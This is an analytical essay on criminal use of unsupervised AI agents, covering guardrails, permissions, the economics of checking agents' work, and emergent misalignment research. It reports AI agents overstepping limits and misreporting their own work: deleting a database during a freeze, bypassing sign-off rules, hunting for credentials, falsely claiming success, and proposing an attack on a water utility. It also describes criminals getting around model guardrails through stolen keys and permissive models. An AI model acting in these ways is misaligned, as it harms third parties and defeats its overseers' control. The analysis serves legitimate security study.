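# Why criminals leave AI agents unsupervised, and where autonomous failures appear first

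## What it means to supervise an AI agent

A criminal can give an AI agent one goal, leave, and come back days later to see what it did. An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, so that it can carry out a task over many steps. Its operator is the person or group that gives it a goal and runs it. Some criminal operators already work much like this. *Inside ARTEX* (2026), a study by the security company Check Point of a hacking platform built from AI agents, describes attackers who set an objective and leave the agents to pursue it. The attackers did look in occasionally, mostly to check progress or ask whether a target had been compromised, according to Gibson (2026) in *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks*. One of them switched to more permissive models after running into guardrails. Guardrails are the limits that developers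 build into a model, a service or an agent's software to stop harmful actions, and they include the model's own refusals.

If criminals supervise their AI agents less than anyone else does, their agents should be the first to go wrong on their own. This prediction sounds plausible but is hard to test, partly because "supervise" covers several acts and "go wrong on their own" covers several kinds of failure.

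### The agent's cycle

An agent works in a loop. The agent framework is the software that connects a model to its tools and coordinates one or more agents. It sends the model the goal and a record of everything done so far. The model writes or revises a plan and chooses an action, such as running a command, opening a page or sending a payment. The framework carries out the action and adds the result to the record, which the model then uses to choose the next action. If a password fails, the agent may try another or look for a different way in on the next turn. The loop ends when the model marks the task as finished, the money or time runs out, or somebody stops it.

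An agent runs unattended when no person reviews or approves the steps between the goal and the result. No step in the agent's loop requires a person. A framework can pause before an action and wait for approval, but only if someone leaves that feature on.

The record of lawful use shows how much this matters. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted 695 documented failures from two public incident databases. They concluded that what a person can know, see, stop and undo when an agent fails depends on both the model and how somebody set the agent up. The same model can fail differently on the same task in another set-up. Their evidence is coarse, though. Incident reports rarely record whether anyone had to approve the agent's actions, so the researchers could only classify cases as low or high autonomy.

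### Where a person can step in

The operator first chooses a model. Developers of commercial models train them to refuse many harmful requests and can monitor how customers use them. An operator who wants to avoid these controls can take an open-weight model, whose files are public, and run or alter it without the developer's supervision.

Supervision also involves permissions, which determine what the agent is technically able to do without asking, such as running commands, using credentials, spending money or reaching the internet. Approving individual steps is a separate control. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, a manual page for its coding agent Codex, makes this distinction explicit by listing two settings. The sandbox mode determines what Codex can do at all, including where it can write files and whether it has network access. The approval policy determines when it must stop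 and ask. An operator can turn off approval requests in any sandbox mode, including the read-only one.

A person can approve an agent's action without checking it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, so the figure alone proves little. But Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions in which it had replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of them refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic was arguing for replacing these prompts with an automatic checker. The testers also had no project of their own at stake, so people guarding their own files may well do better. A more telling comparison is that users reject 39% of the whole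 plans the agent presents for approval, which suggests that people look harder when there is something worth reading.

Somebody can review the result after the run, but this is a weaker check than it sounds because the reviewer is often reading the agent's own account of what it did. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users about a range of failures. The failures that users rated most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice. The survey didn't test what users actually notice, but its result fits this problem, since a false report of success looks the same as a true one until somebody checks it against a separate record, such as a bank account.

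An operator can be ready to stop a run without approving each step. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises usage data in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. A count of approvals alone would have made these users look careless.

Last, somebody may have to answer for the harm in court or pay for it themselves. This doesn't correct the run that caused the damage, but it gives the operator a reason to carry out the other parts of supervision.

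Engineers have often put automation on a single ladder. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the habit to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for the remote control of undersea machines, and follows it to the levels that the car industry uses for automated driving. For AI agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, proposed five levels, running from a user who directs all the work to one who can only watch the logs and press an emergency off-switch. Their ladder measures the user's involvement and nothing else. They keep it apart from what they call agency, which depends on the tools the agent has, and they give an example of each mixed case. With Codex added, the combinations look like this:

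| | Close involvement of a person | No involvement |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow permissions** | Codex limited to reading files, asking before any edit or command (OpenAI) | An agent with only a calculator, working through sums in the background all day (Feng and colleagues) |
| **Wide permissions** | An agent with many tools that keeps asking its user for feedback (Feng and colleagues) | Codex with no sandbox and no approval prompts, a setting its maker advises against (OpenAI) |

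So evidence that criminals give their agents broad access does not show that they fail to watch those agents, which requires separate evidence.

### What counts as an autonomous failure

An autonomous failure is harmful or unwanted behaviour that comes from the agent's own choices rather than its operator's instructions. The agent does not need to have aims beyond the task, secret or otherwise, and in most known cases it had none.

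The most mundane kind of failure is plain error, especially a false report of success, which misleads the operator first. Mittal and colleagues identified 23 kinds of failure in 163,487 Reddit posts about agent use, including false claims of completion. Criminals receive such claims too. Gibson writes that some ARTEX agents mistook a successful reply from a server for a successful theft of cryptocurrency.

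Overreach is more serious. The agent pursues its goal by means, or against targets, that its operator did not allow. Wang and colleagues describe two well-known cases, both from lawful use. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a founder's production database during a freeze on all changes. The same year, Amazon's agent Kiro, assigned to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's elevated access and got around the rule that two people must sign off on production changes. Kiro took a cloud service in mainland China offline for roughly thirteen hours, affecting people who had never dealt with the agent.

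Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives smaller examples from the company's internal incident log. In one, an agent hit an authentication error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other credentials. Anthropic calls this overeager behaviour and distinguishes it from honest mistakes, such as treating a shared resource as a private test copy. The distinction is useful to model designers, but an outsider looking at the damage often can't tell which occurred. Both count as overreach if the action fell outside what the operator allowed.

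An agent can also keep running after its operator has lost interest or control. In the mild version, the agent uses time and computing power without making progress. Mittal and colleagues found that this is among the failures users meet most often and is the least researched of them. In the grave version, a criminal's agent would go on attacking from a rented server after its operator had been arrested or had forgotten about it. Hilt and McArdle, of the security company Trend Micro, go further and predict criminal enterprises that run independently of the people who created them. They expect this in the long term, and Trend Micro sells defences against it, so the prediction is best read as a hypothesis.

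Autonomous failure is different from misuse, where the agent does the harm it was told to do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) defines misuse as a user intentionally instructing the system to cause harm, against the developer's wishes. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, codes an incident as misuse when the system worked as designed but somebody used it to cause harm. An agent that breaks into a bank because its operator asked it to has not failed in the sense used here, even if the operator wasn't watching. Most crime that people commit with agents will be misuse, which is not evidence either way about autonomous failure. Hijacking is also misuse, because when an agent follows instructions that an attacker planted in a web page, the harm comes from a person's instructions, though not the operator's.

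Shah and colleagues warn that real cases will often mix their categories. Criminal cases are also hard to classify because an agent can overreach only if there is a limit to exceed. When a lawful user orders a freeze on changes, it is easy to see when the agent violates it. But a criminal who types "get me cryptocurrency" and names no limits has allowed nearly everything, so a break-in at some unrelated company may count as carrying out the order. Looser instructions therefore mean that fewer actions count as autonomous failures, however extreme the agent's behaviour.

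*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that a harmful outcome cannot by itself show that a system departed from what its user wanted, because intentions are easy to reconstruct after the fact. The instruction as the operator typed it and the log of what followed are better evidence, while a criminal's later claim that "I never told it to do that" is very weak evidence.

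### The argument in five premises

We examine the argument that autonomous failures appear first in criminal operations, stating each premise below with what would refute it.

1. **Criminals remove guardrails and grant their agents wide permissions.** Seized servers or exposed consoles would refute this if most of them held commercial models with their refusals intact, or agents that their operators had fenced in with spending caps and lists of approved targets. The premise could also fail by halves. A criminal might strip out every refusal and still keep the agent away from the wallet.

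2. **Criminals check little.** Logs in which operators regularly approve steps, redirect the work or test results before setting the next goal would count against this. Silence in a log is weaker support than it looks, since an operator can read along without typing anything.

3. **Criminals value deniability, and this discourages checking.** Deniability is the ability to say, to a court, to others or to oneself, that one did not order or know of an act. There are two claims here, one about what criminals want and one about what the wish makes them do. The second would fall if criminals neglected their agents just as much where ignorance offered them no protection, because then the cost of their time would explain the neglect.

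4. **So criminals' agents receive less correction than anyone else's, and did so first.** Correction means any human act that stops, reverses or redirects an agent, whether the operator or an outsider does it. The "so" is doing a lot of work. Premises 1 to 3 concern only operators, while victims, hosting companies, model developers and the police can also shut an agent down. The premise fails if outsiders make up for what criminal operators neglect. It also fails if lawful users leave their agents equally alone, or did so earlier.

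5. **Failures appear first where correction is weakest.** A dated series of cases would refute this if the earliest ones came from closely supervised places. That could easily happen if the strength of the model or the difficulty of the task matters more than the supervision. The word "appear" also needs pinning down. If it means "occur", weak correction may bring failures forward. If it means "come to light", weak correction may do the opposite, because an agent that nobody watches can go wrong for weeks without anyone writing it down.

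## Why criminals choose agents without guardrails and give them wide permissions

A refusal is a bigger problem for someone who leaves an agent unattended than for someone at a chat window, who can do the refused part by hand. Suppose an operator starts an agent on Friday and goes away for the weekend. If the model refuses on the second of forty steps, the agent may stop there or keep retrying, and the operator finds out on Monday. A criminal who plans to be absent therefore has an extra reason to want a model that doesn't refuse. So the conditions in the argument's first premise (few guardrails, wide permissions) and its second (little checking) probably tend to occur together.

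### What guardrails cost a criminal

Besides losing time, a criminal risks having the developer spot the attack and close the account, which would stop the agent in the middle of the job. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes bans on accounts linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing company data and demanding payment to keep it private. An account can also give the developer a record of what the criminal asked for.

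Criminals can get around the ban by using somebody else's account. An access key is a string of characters that lets a program use a paid AI service, which bills the key's owner. Anthropic found that one hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. When ShinyHunters affiliates came across a victim's AI keys, they switched to using them for their own attacks, in one case for about three weeks. The thief gets free computing, and the traffic appears to come from the legitimate customer.

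However, average underground prices for AI credentials more than doubled during 2026, according to a Google finding reported by SecurityBrief US, a trade news site. Buyers also get cheated. Anthropic describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold cheap access to Anthropic's model, Claude, but secretly passed requests to a different model and stole the customers' credentials.

The rising prices for stolen access to guarded models are evidence against the simple claim that criminals choose agents without guardrails. Some buyers may only want cheap help with ordinary programming, but criminals would have little reason to steal access to these models if the guardrails made them useless for crime.

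### Why permission limits protect so little

Lawful users restrict agents mostly to protect their own property. Replit's agent, for example, deleted a production database that belonged to the founder using it. A criminal's agent works in someone else's database, so the victim bears the loss if it deletes the wrong table. The agent may run on a rented server that the criminal can replace within the hour. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group that kept its malware on such disposable servers. A spending cap also matters much less to a criminal using a stolen key, because the key's owner gets the bill.

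Criminals give agents wide permissions partly because hacking requires them. An agent that breaks into networks has to run commands, reach the internet and use the passwords it finds. An honest security tester's agent needs the same permissions, but it also has a list of permitted targets. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), the developer of the ARTEX hacking platform meant it for authorised tests within defined scopes. Criminals used its tools without keeping to those scopes.

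Opportunistic criminals have a reason to give agents wide permissions, because limiting an agent to a list of targets loses them money. ThreatDown's *The AI era of cybercrime has arrived* (2026) describes an attacker with no background in industrial control systems who directed Claude to search broadly for weak points. Without being asked, the model found the control interface of a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, identified it as critical infrastructure and recommended attacking it. The attack failed, but the attacker would probably never have learned of the utility if they had restricted the agent's search beforehand.

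Some criminals work more carefully. Anthropic tracked a Russian-speaking, financially motivated actor who kept a scope file for each target, had agents work through it, and put their findings through a second test before adding them to a report. The file was probably meant mainly to assign work, not to restrict the agents. The actor also ran other agents that looked for flaws in live systems and exploited them without human supervision.

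An agent's mistakes can also hurt the criminal using it. The agent may crash a server and destroy the data its operator hoped to sell, or set off an alarm and lose access to the network. The FBI notes that ARTEX produces a lot of noisy traffic but often finishes before defenders can organise a response. A thief who needs three hours can tolerate this, but a spy who wants to read a ministry's mail for a year has much more to lose from being detected. The case for wide permissions is therefore weaker for espionage than for theft.

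Criminals do have some things of their own to protect. An agent with access to the operator's wallet could send the proceeds to the wrong address, and one that logs in from the operator's home connection could reveal the operator's name. It is reasonable to guess from these motives that criminals keep their agents away from both.

Criminals also have reason to protect their own access keys. The model receives the whole record on every turn, so a key typed into the chat goes to whichever company hosts the model and may stay in logs that others could find. Keeping keys in configuration files is also risky. SecurityBrief US reports that thieves now target the files used by coding assistants, which can hold keys in plain text.

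Criminals do not always protect what they have reason to protect. One French-speaking ShinyHunters affiliate exposed the address of their own staging server, several access tokens for their Telegram bots and the login details for their proxy.

### Which models criminals choose

Check Point's ARTEX study provides the clearest single case of a criminal leaving a guarded model. Gibson reports that American models appeared on three of the ten exposed installations. The researchers saw guardrails trigger only with Anthropic's Opus 5.5, and the operator then switched to more permissive Chinese models. This is only one operator, but switching was easy because ARTEX has no model of its own and connects to outside providers, so an operator can change models without rebuilding the attack.

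The FBI reports that Chinese models are the most common on attackers' ARTEX installations and that DeepSeek's Flash family dominates. It attributes this to the balance of capabilities, the relatively low cost, and a lack of observable guardrails in this kind of work. The FBI cites other sources for the claim, and Check Point's study may well be one of them, so the two accounts should probably count as one piece of evidence.

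It is hard to tell whether criminals chose these models for their low price or because they rarely refused. An agent that runs for days sends a very large number of requests, so a criminal might have picked a cheap model even if it sometimes refused. The FBI's account also doesn't suggest that anyone had to remove the models' guardrails first. These operators found a commercial model that didn't block their work and used it more or less unmodified.

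There is a large market in models stripped of their guardrails. In July 2026, ThreatDown counted over 6,000 models on the public site Hugging Face that their publishers labelled as free of guardrails. *AI Cybercrime Report Warns of Emerging AI-Powered Threats* (Underhill, 2026) gives the figure as more than 6,600. People downloaded these models more than 22 million times in 30 days. Criminals who run a model on their own machine also face no risk of a ban.

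Those figures measure supply and provide very little evidence about criminals. Publishers chose the labels themselves. Download counts don't show whether a user is a fraudster or a novelist, and they can include repeated downloads by a single script. ThreatDown also sells protection against the threat it is counting.

Some users have legitimate reasons for wanting a model without guardrails. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) examined models for court work, where summaries must include what the defendant did. Inspection showed that the original model sometimes left out crucial details of the offence that a version without refusals kept.

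Other evidence shows criminals still using mainstream models. ThreatDown's researchers traced the infrastructure behind some of the most active malicious AI tools and found that they run on models rented from ordinary providers. Google reported in February 2026 that Xanthorox, an underground service sold as an independent model, relied on commercial models whose safeguards it had bypassed. Buyers of such services get fewer refusals, but a mainstream developer may still be able to see the traffic and cut it off.

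The first half of the premise holds only in a weaker form. Criminals prefer models that don't stop them, but downloading a model with its guardrails removed is only one of several ways to get one. The method matters because criminals who rent a model still have an outsider involved, unlike those who run one on their own computers.

### The price in capability

A permissive model may be worse at hacking. In July 2026 the British and American governments' AI testing bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive operations, but that it was clearly weaker than its American rivals. In a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20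 hours, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best publicly released closed models completed it in six and seven.

The gap would be smaller for a criminal, because the testers had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, which are still on in the public versions that customers rent. In an unattended run, a weaker model that attempts every step may well get further than a stronger one that refuses at step three. The simulation also had no defenders, which probably inflated all the models' results.

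The gap is also shrinking. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, cites a broader comparison by the UK institute, in which recent open-weight models performed as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. A lag of half a year matters little to a thief targeting neglected servers, though it would matter more to someone attacking a well-defended bank.

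Guardrails may be holding on the most capable models. In the cyber operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, the attackers used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and the company found no malicious cyber activity on its stronger Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic points to the extra safeguards on those models as an explanation. It can only report what it detected, but the pattern fits criminals settling for the best model that will carry out their requests.

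Moonshot has tried to change the trade-off from the other side. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that in October 2026 the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of its next open-weight model. The aim was to leave the model less able to attack, whatever it was willing to do. Moonshot compared the versions on its in-house test of exploiting real software flaws:

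| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released, without the material | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained with the material | 90.5% |

The cut doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. This effect will probably last longer than a refusal does, because anyone who downloads the model would have to teach it the missing skills again. But the rest of the new training had raised the score so much that criminals still got a much better tool than they had in the summer.

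Criminals could also switch to another developer's model. DeepSeek's model scored higher than the trimmed Kimi, and it belongs to the Flash family that already dominates on ARTEX. One developer acting alone can't do much about what is freely available. If all the developers of strong open-weight models trimmed theirs too, criminals would have to give up some capability to get a permissive model.

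The abilities that make an agent useful without supervision keep improving. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of 65.7% for the new model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents on realistic tasks, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. An agent needs to recover from errors and finish long tasks whether it is fixing a program or breaking into one, so no developer can leave these abilities out of training without making the product much less useful.

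### Whether a stripped model still obeys its operator

Everything so far assumes that removing a model's refusals changes nothing else about it. If removing them also made the model less reliable at doing what its operator wants, criminals' agents would go wrong more often for a reason unrelated to supervision.

This worry comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which narrow harmful training spreads to unrelated behaviour. Betley, Tan and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training the finished model further on a small set of examples. These were programs with security holes, written for users who had not asked for insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves and advocated the eradication of humanity, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar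 and colleagues, 2026).

How often this happened depended on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives the original rates as 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected and 6% on 48 they had fixed in advance. The lower figure is the better guide to the model's general behavior.

The control experiments are the most relevant to criminals. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) notes that the effect did not appear in models trained on secure code, or on insecure code presented as teaching material. The insecure code could be the same with or without the teaching context, so the code alone can't explain the effect. One reading is that the model trained without that context learned to secretly work against its user, while the model trained with it learned to give users what they had asked for.

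A model that has merely stopped refusing looks more like the second, because it complies with open requests, as its operator wants. On this reading, removing refusals should not make an agent act against the criminal using it, but training it on examples of deceived users might. This reading could be wrong, since Domingues and colleagues describe the cause as contested and cite experiments in which apparently harmless training data produced the same effect.

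*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, a later paper, gets closer to the mechanism. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a mid-sized open-weight model, the researchers found a pattern of internal activity that existed before any harmful training. Suppressing the pattern during fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while strengthening it in the original model raised the rate to as high as 45.4%. These results suggest that harmful training activates something an ordinary model already contains, but they come from only one model.

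Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that harmful training damages a model's answers to some questions more than others, and that the model's internal activity before that training partly predicts which ones. Two models stripped of their guardrails could therefore go wrong on different questions.

Domingues and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on thirteen datasets known to cause the effect and scored the results on 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour. They left out test items on the same subject as the training data. For twelve of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with harmless answers, and these showed almost no effect. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment misbehaved in very different ways.

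It is hard to infer disloyalty from a single score, because for four of the eight behaviours, including dangerous content and help with weapons of mass destruction, a refusal counts as a good answer. A model that had only lost its refusals would score worse on all four while still serving its operator well. Deception, hallucination and sycophancy should matter more to the operator, and the benchmark scores them separately. The evidence on these is still indirect, because Domingues and colleagues scored answers to prompts, not the actions of an agent using tools unsupervised for a week. They also trained each model only once on each dataset.

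The most direct evidence comes from the study of court work, which compared a model before and after its refusals were removed. Its score on a standard test of following instructions changed by at most one point, while its score on TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell by 7.1. If this carries over to longer tasks, an agent without refusals would probably follow orders about as well as before but be somewhat less reliable about facts. TruthfulQA doesn't test how accurately a model reports on its own work, so the drop doesn't show that such an agent would more often falsely claim to have stolen something, which is the failure an absent operator is least able to catch.

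## When checking an agent's work pays and when it does not

An operator who stayed at the screen might catch a false report of success, but staying takes time. Reviewing a step is worthwhile when its cost, c, is less than the expected loss it prevents, p × r × L. Here p is the chance that the step is wrong, r is the chance that the review catches the mistake, and L is the loss the operator would bear if nobody caught it.

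L covers only the operator's own loss, so it includes damage to other people only to the extent that somebody makes the operator pay for it. Lawful firms and criminals differ in how much of that damage they have to pay for.

In this example with invented numbers, an agent gets 1% of its steps wrong, a review catches 80% of mistakes, and each review costs $1. A mistake costs the operator $50 and does $5,000 of harm to others. We assume that the firm has to pay for all of that harm and the criminal for none of it. The last row differs only in that the criminal has a foothold, meaning hidden access to a victim's network, which is worth $20,000 and which one mistake would lose.

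| Operator | L | Expected loss that a $1 check prevents | Does checking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful firm | $5,050 | $40.40 | Yes |
| Criminal with little at stake | $50 | $0.40 | No |
| Criminal with a foothold to protect | $20,000 | $160 | Yes |

With these numbers, checking starts to pay once a mistake costs the operator more than $125. The criminal in the middle row is not far below that. If the agent got 3% of its steps wrong instead of 1%, a check would prevent $1.20 of losses and the criminal should start checking. The rule therefore implies that criminals should sometimes check, and that they should watch a bad agent more closely than a good one.

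*Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives almost the same rule for chains of agents that pass work to one another. It adds that a check on what an agent receives can't catch the mistakes the agent then makes itself, so even a perfect check is worth little if most errors arise there. Checking also changes how many errors later agents inherit, so an operator can't work out the answer for one step and repeat it down the chain.

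### How much checking is enough

The rule determines whether to check, but a reviewer also has to decide how long to spend. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) treats checking as a search in which each further minute is less likely to turn up a mistake. In its example, a reviewer needs five minutes on average to find a mistake when there is one and ten to repair it, and loses 600 minutes if the mistake is missed. Checking is not worth the time when fewer than about 0.85% of the drafts are wrong.

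Suppose instead that the reviewer escapes nine-tenths of the damage and loses only 60 minutes. By the same formula, the threshold is 10%. If 20% of the drafts are wrong, both reviewers should check, but the one who bears the full loss should spend about 16 minutes on each draft and the other about three and a half. The first reviewer then lets mistakes through in 0.85% of the drafts and the second in 10%. A criminal can therefore review everything an agent does and still let through about twelve times as many mistakes as a firm would.

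These results assume that the reviewer knows how often the agent is wrong, which itself takes checking to find out. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%, a reviewer needs 352 drafts in a row with no mistakes. For a 10% threshold, 29 are enough, so an operator with little to lose from a mistake can also stop checking much sooner.

An operator who trusts the agent too much will check less than the rule recommends. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer that could look up nine figures in company filings before passing a draft. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. In one comparison, 30% of the drafts contained a wrong figure. When the reviewer was given the correct rate, it passed none of the faulty drafts. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the 40.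 The test covered one model following time values in its instructions, so it is weak evidence about people. But criminals whose agents overstate their success are in a similar position to the misinformed reviewer.

### The harm a criminal does not pay for

The economics paper *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) studies people who cannot pay for all the harm they might cause. Someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability the same as a $30,000 one, because $30,000 is the most they can lose. In the model, people who are liable for any accident they cause take more care the more they own, and take none below some level of wealth.

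A successful thief may have plenty of money but escape paying because he is hard to find. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, argue for treating this as a separate problem from being too poor to pay. The difference matters for the checking rule because a shortage of money limits only the largest losses, while a low chance of being caught reduces expected losses of every size. If the criminal in the example had a 1% chance of having to pay the $5,000, it would add only $50 to L. A check would then prevent $0.80 of losses, which is still less than it costs.

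Checking would make sense once a firm's chance of paying for the harm it did to others reached 1.5%. This low threshold favours lawful firms. A firm that expected to pay for only a tenth of that harm would still save $4.40 with every $1 check, so it would have a good reason to check even if it were not especially conscientious and the courts were imperfect.

Checking does not pay for some lawful operators either. In the model in *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), a firm's calculation understates the damage from an AI security breach when outsiders bear part of the loss. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* by Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), firms choose a budget for checking their agents, which grows with their liability and the number of agents they run. As liability approaches zero, the budget falls to the minimum feasible.

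Catalini and colleagues were writing about companies, but a criminal who expects never to be held liable is an extreme case of what they describe. People who do face liability can also check less if the consequences of a missed defect feel remote. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that skimming then becomes rational, even for a reviewer who means to be careful. The theory therefore predicts that criminals check less than a firm facing serious liability, but not that they check less than every lawful user.

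### What happens at scale

A campaign of 400,000 agent messages, about the size of one real case, would take about 1,100 hours to read at ten seconds per message, or 28 working weeks. If the attack lasted one weekend, a person who read for all 48 hours would get through about 4% of the messages.

Reading everything an agent does may not be worthwhile, even though ten seconds of a person's time costs only about 7 cents at $25 an hour. A ten-second skim won't catch much, and the operator gives up whatever else they could have done with their hours, which for a thief with a working agent may be starting another attack.

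An operator who can't read everything has to choose what to check. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) shows that, for a fixed number of checks that take equal effort, it is best to start where a check removes the most error and work downwards. For a thief, the first things to check are probably the address of the wallet that receives the money and the agent's claim to have broken in. The ARTEX attackers who looked in to ask whether a target had been compromised were doing roughly this. The share of messages that a criminal reads is therefore a poor measure of supervision, since reading twenty well-chosen ones may be enough.

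Choosing which outputs to check is harder if the agent doesn't indicate when it is unsure. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) measured this on the kind of document work that financial firms do every day. When the AI tools did not state their confidence, a person had to review all of the output. When they had to cite sources and state their confidence, the share needing review fell to 49%, and the errors that slipped through stayed within the 1% limit in 17 of 20 set-ups. Nobody has shown that hacking agents would do as well. Even if they did, reading half of 400,000 messages would take about 540 hours.

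Having another agent read the output makes each check cost very little, but it may not work well. In Ahuja's tests, tools that also reread and corrected their own output took 2.3 times as long as those that didn't, with no detectable gain in accuracy. Catalini and colleagues warn that a checker and a worker built on similar models will tend to miss the same things. Automated review could still improve a criminal's results, and for a crime that costs little to commit, it may be the only kind of review worth having. But correction here means correction by a human, so automated review can make an agent more reliable without adding any human supervision.

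### Which crimes to leave unattended

Herley (2014), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, divides attacks by how their costs grow with the number of targets. Doubling the number of targets hardly raises the cost of a scalable attack, such as mass phishing. The cost of a non-scalable attack rises in proportion to the number of targets, because each one takes effort. Human review of each victim's case adds effort per target, so it makes a scalable attack non-scalable and removes the main advantage of mass crime.

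The income per victim is usually too small to cover the cost of checking an agent's work. Herley cites a network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 and apparently earned its owners $2.7 million. *Where Do All the Attacks Go* (2011) points out that knowing a dog's name may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the names are worth.

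AI agents change this calculation by doing the work for each target. Hilt and McArdle expect frauds that once needed too much human labour to become profitable, such as talking to thousands of people to find the few who will fall for a scam. If a fraud is profitable only because no person does the talking, having a person read the conversations may well make it unprofitable. Crimes that agents make newly profitable should therefore be among the least supervised.

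Even a mass fraudster has two things worth checking. The first is anything the agent copies into every message. A wrong wallet address in the template loses every payment, and reading the template takes a minute. The second is the payout. Herley argues that turning access into money is much harder than getting access. Banks reverse fraudulent transfers once they discover them, so thieves often need a money mule, a person who accepts the transfer and sends the money on in a form that nobody can reverse. Mules are scarce and each is good for one or two uses, so the operator has reason to check a transfer before the agent wastes a mule on it.

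### Which crimes to supervise

*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* explains that an attacker who spends effort on each target reaches fewer of them and so needs richer ones. Richer targets also justify supervision. With the $20,000 foothold from the example, a $1 check pays even if the agent makes only one mistake in 16,000 steps. Even a reviewer who catches just one mistake in twenty prevents $10 of losses per check. The stakes are lower before the break-in, when the operator has no foothold to lose. The same criminal might sensibly ignore an agent while it tries a thousand companies and start watching when it gets into a valuable one.

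Criminals should check tools they plan to reuse for a similar reason, because a flaw in the tool would spoil every attack that depends on it. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes an attacker who had about a dozen agents write malware and test it against several security products. A person reviewed the results between rounds, and the attacker went on to deploy ransomware. The attacker had good reason to check the agents' work, because they claimed near-universal success in their own documents and the evidence did not fully support that claim. This is only one case, and Sophos makes one of the products tested.

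Extortion is more complicated. A ransomware gang encrypts a victim's files and sells back the key, and victims pay only if they think the gang will restore their files. *Ransomware and Reputation* (Cartwright and Cartwright, 2019) models a gang that faces one victim after another. Returning the files costs the gang something, mainly because many victims need help with decryption. If victims can't tell one gang from another, a broken promise does the gang no particular harm, so it should never return any files. If a single broken promise would stop every later victim from paying, the gang should keep all its promises unless it cares almost nothing about the future. In one numerical example, it should keep them as long as it values the next period's income at 2% or more of the same sum today. If victims judge by a long record, occasional cheating can be profitable.

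An agent that loses a decryption key, or demands a second payment from a victim who has already paid, breaks the gang's promise to its victims. A gang that depends on its reputation therefore has reason to supervise negotiations and the return of files, even if it leaves the break-in to the agent. An attacker whom future victims couldn't recognize has much less reason to do so. Reputation may also be becoming less important. *Game Theory of Data-selling Ransomware* finds that it is critical in older forms of ransomware but not in the newest, where attackers can sell the stolen data.

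Spies lose more than thieves do when they are detected, and they also need to check their agents' work at a different time. *When Should Users Check* (2025) frames the timing of checks as a balance between the burden of confirming steps and the effort of recovering from errors. A thief whose agent wrecks a rented server can rent another, but a spy can't undo an alarm. Reading the log afterwards therefore prevents nothing, r is effectively zero, and checking helps only if the spy approves the risky step before the agent takes it.

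These are the resulting predictions:

| Crime | What a mistake costs the operator | Predicted supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Mass phishing, or scanning for neglected servers | One of many interchangeable victims | Almost none, except for templates and payouts |
| Theft from one valuable target | A foothold that is hard to replace | Little before the break-in, close after it |
| Extortion by a gang with a known name | Later victims' willingness to pay | Close during negotiations and the return of files |
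| Extortion by an attacker nobody can identify | One ransom | Little |
| Espionage | Months of future access | Close, with approval before risky steps |

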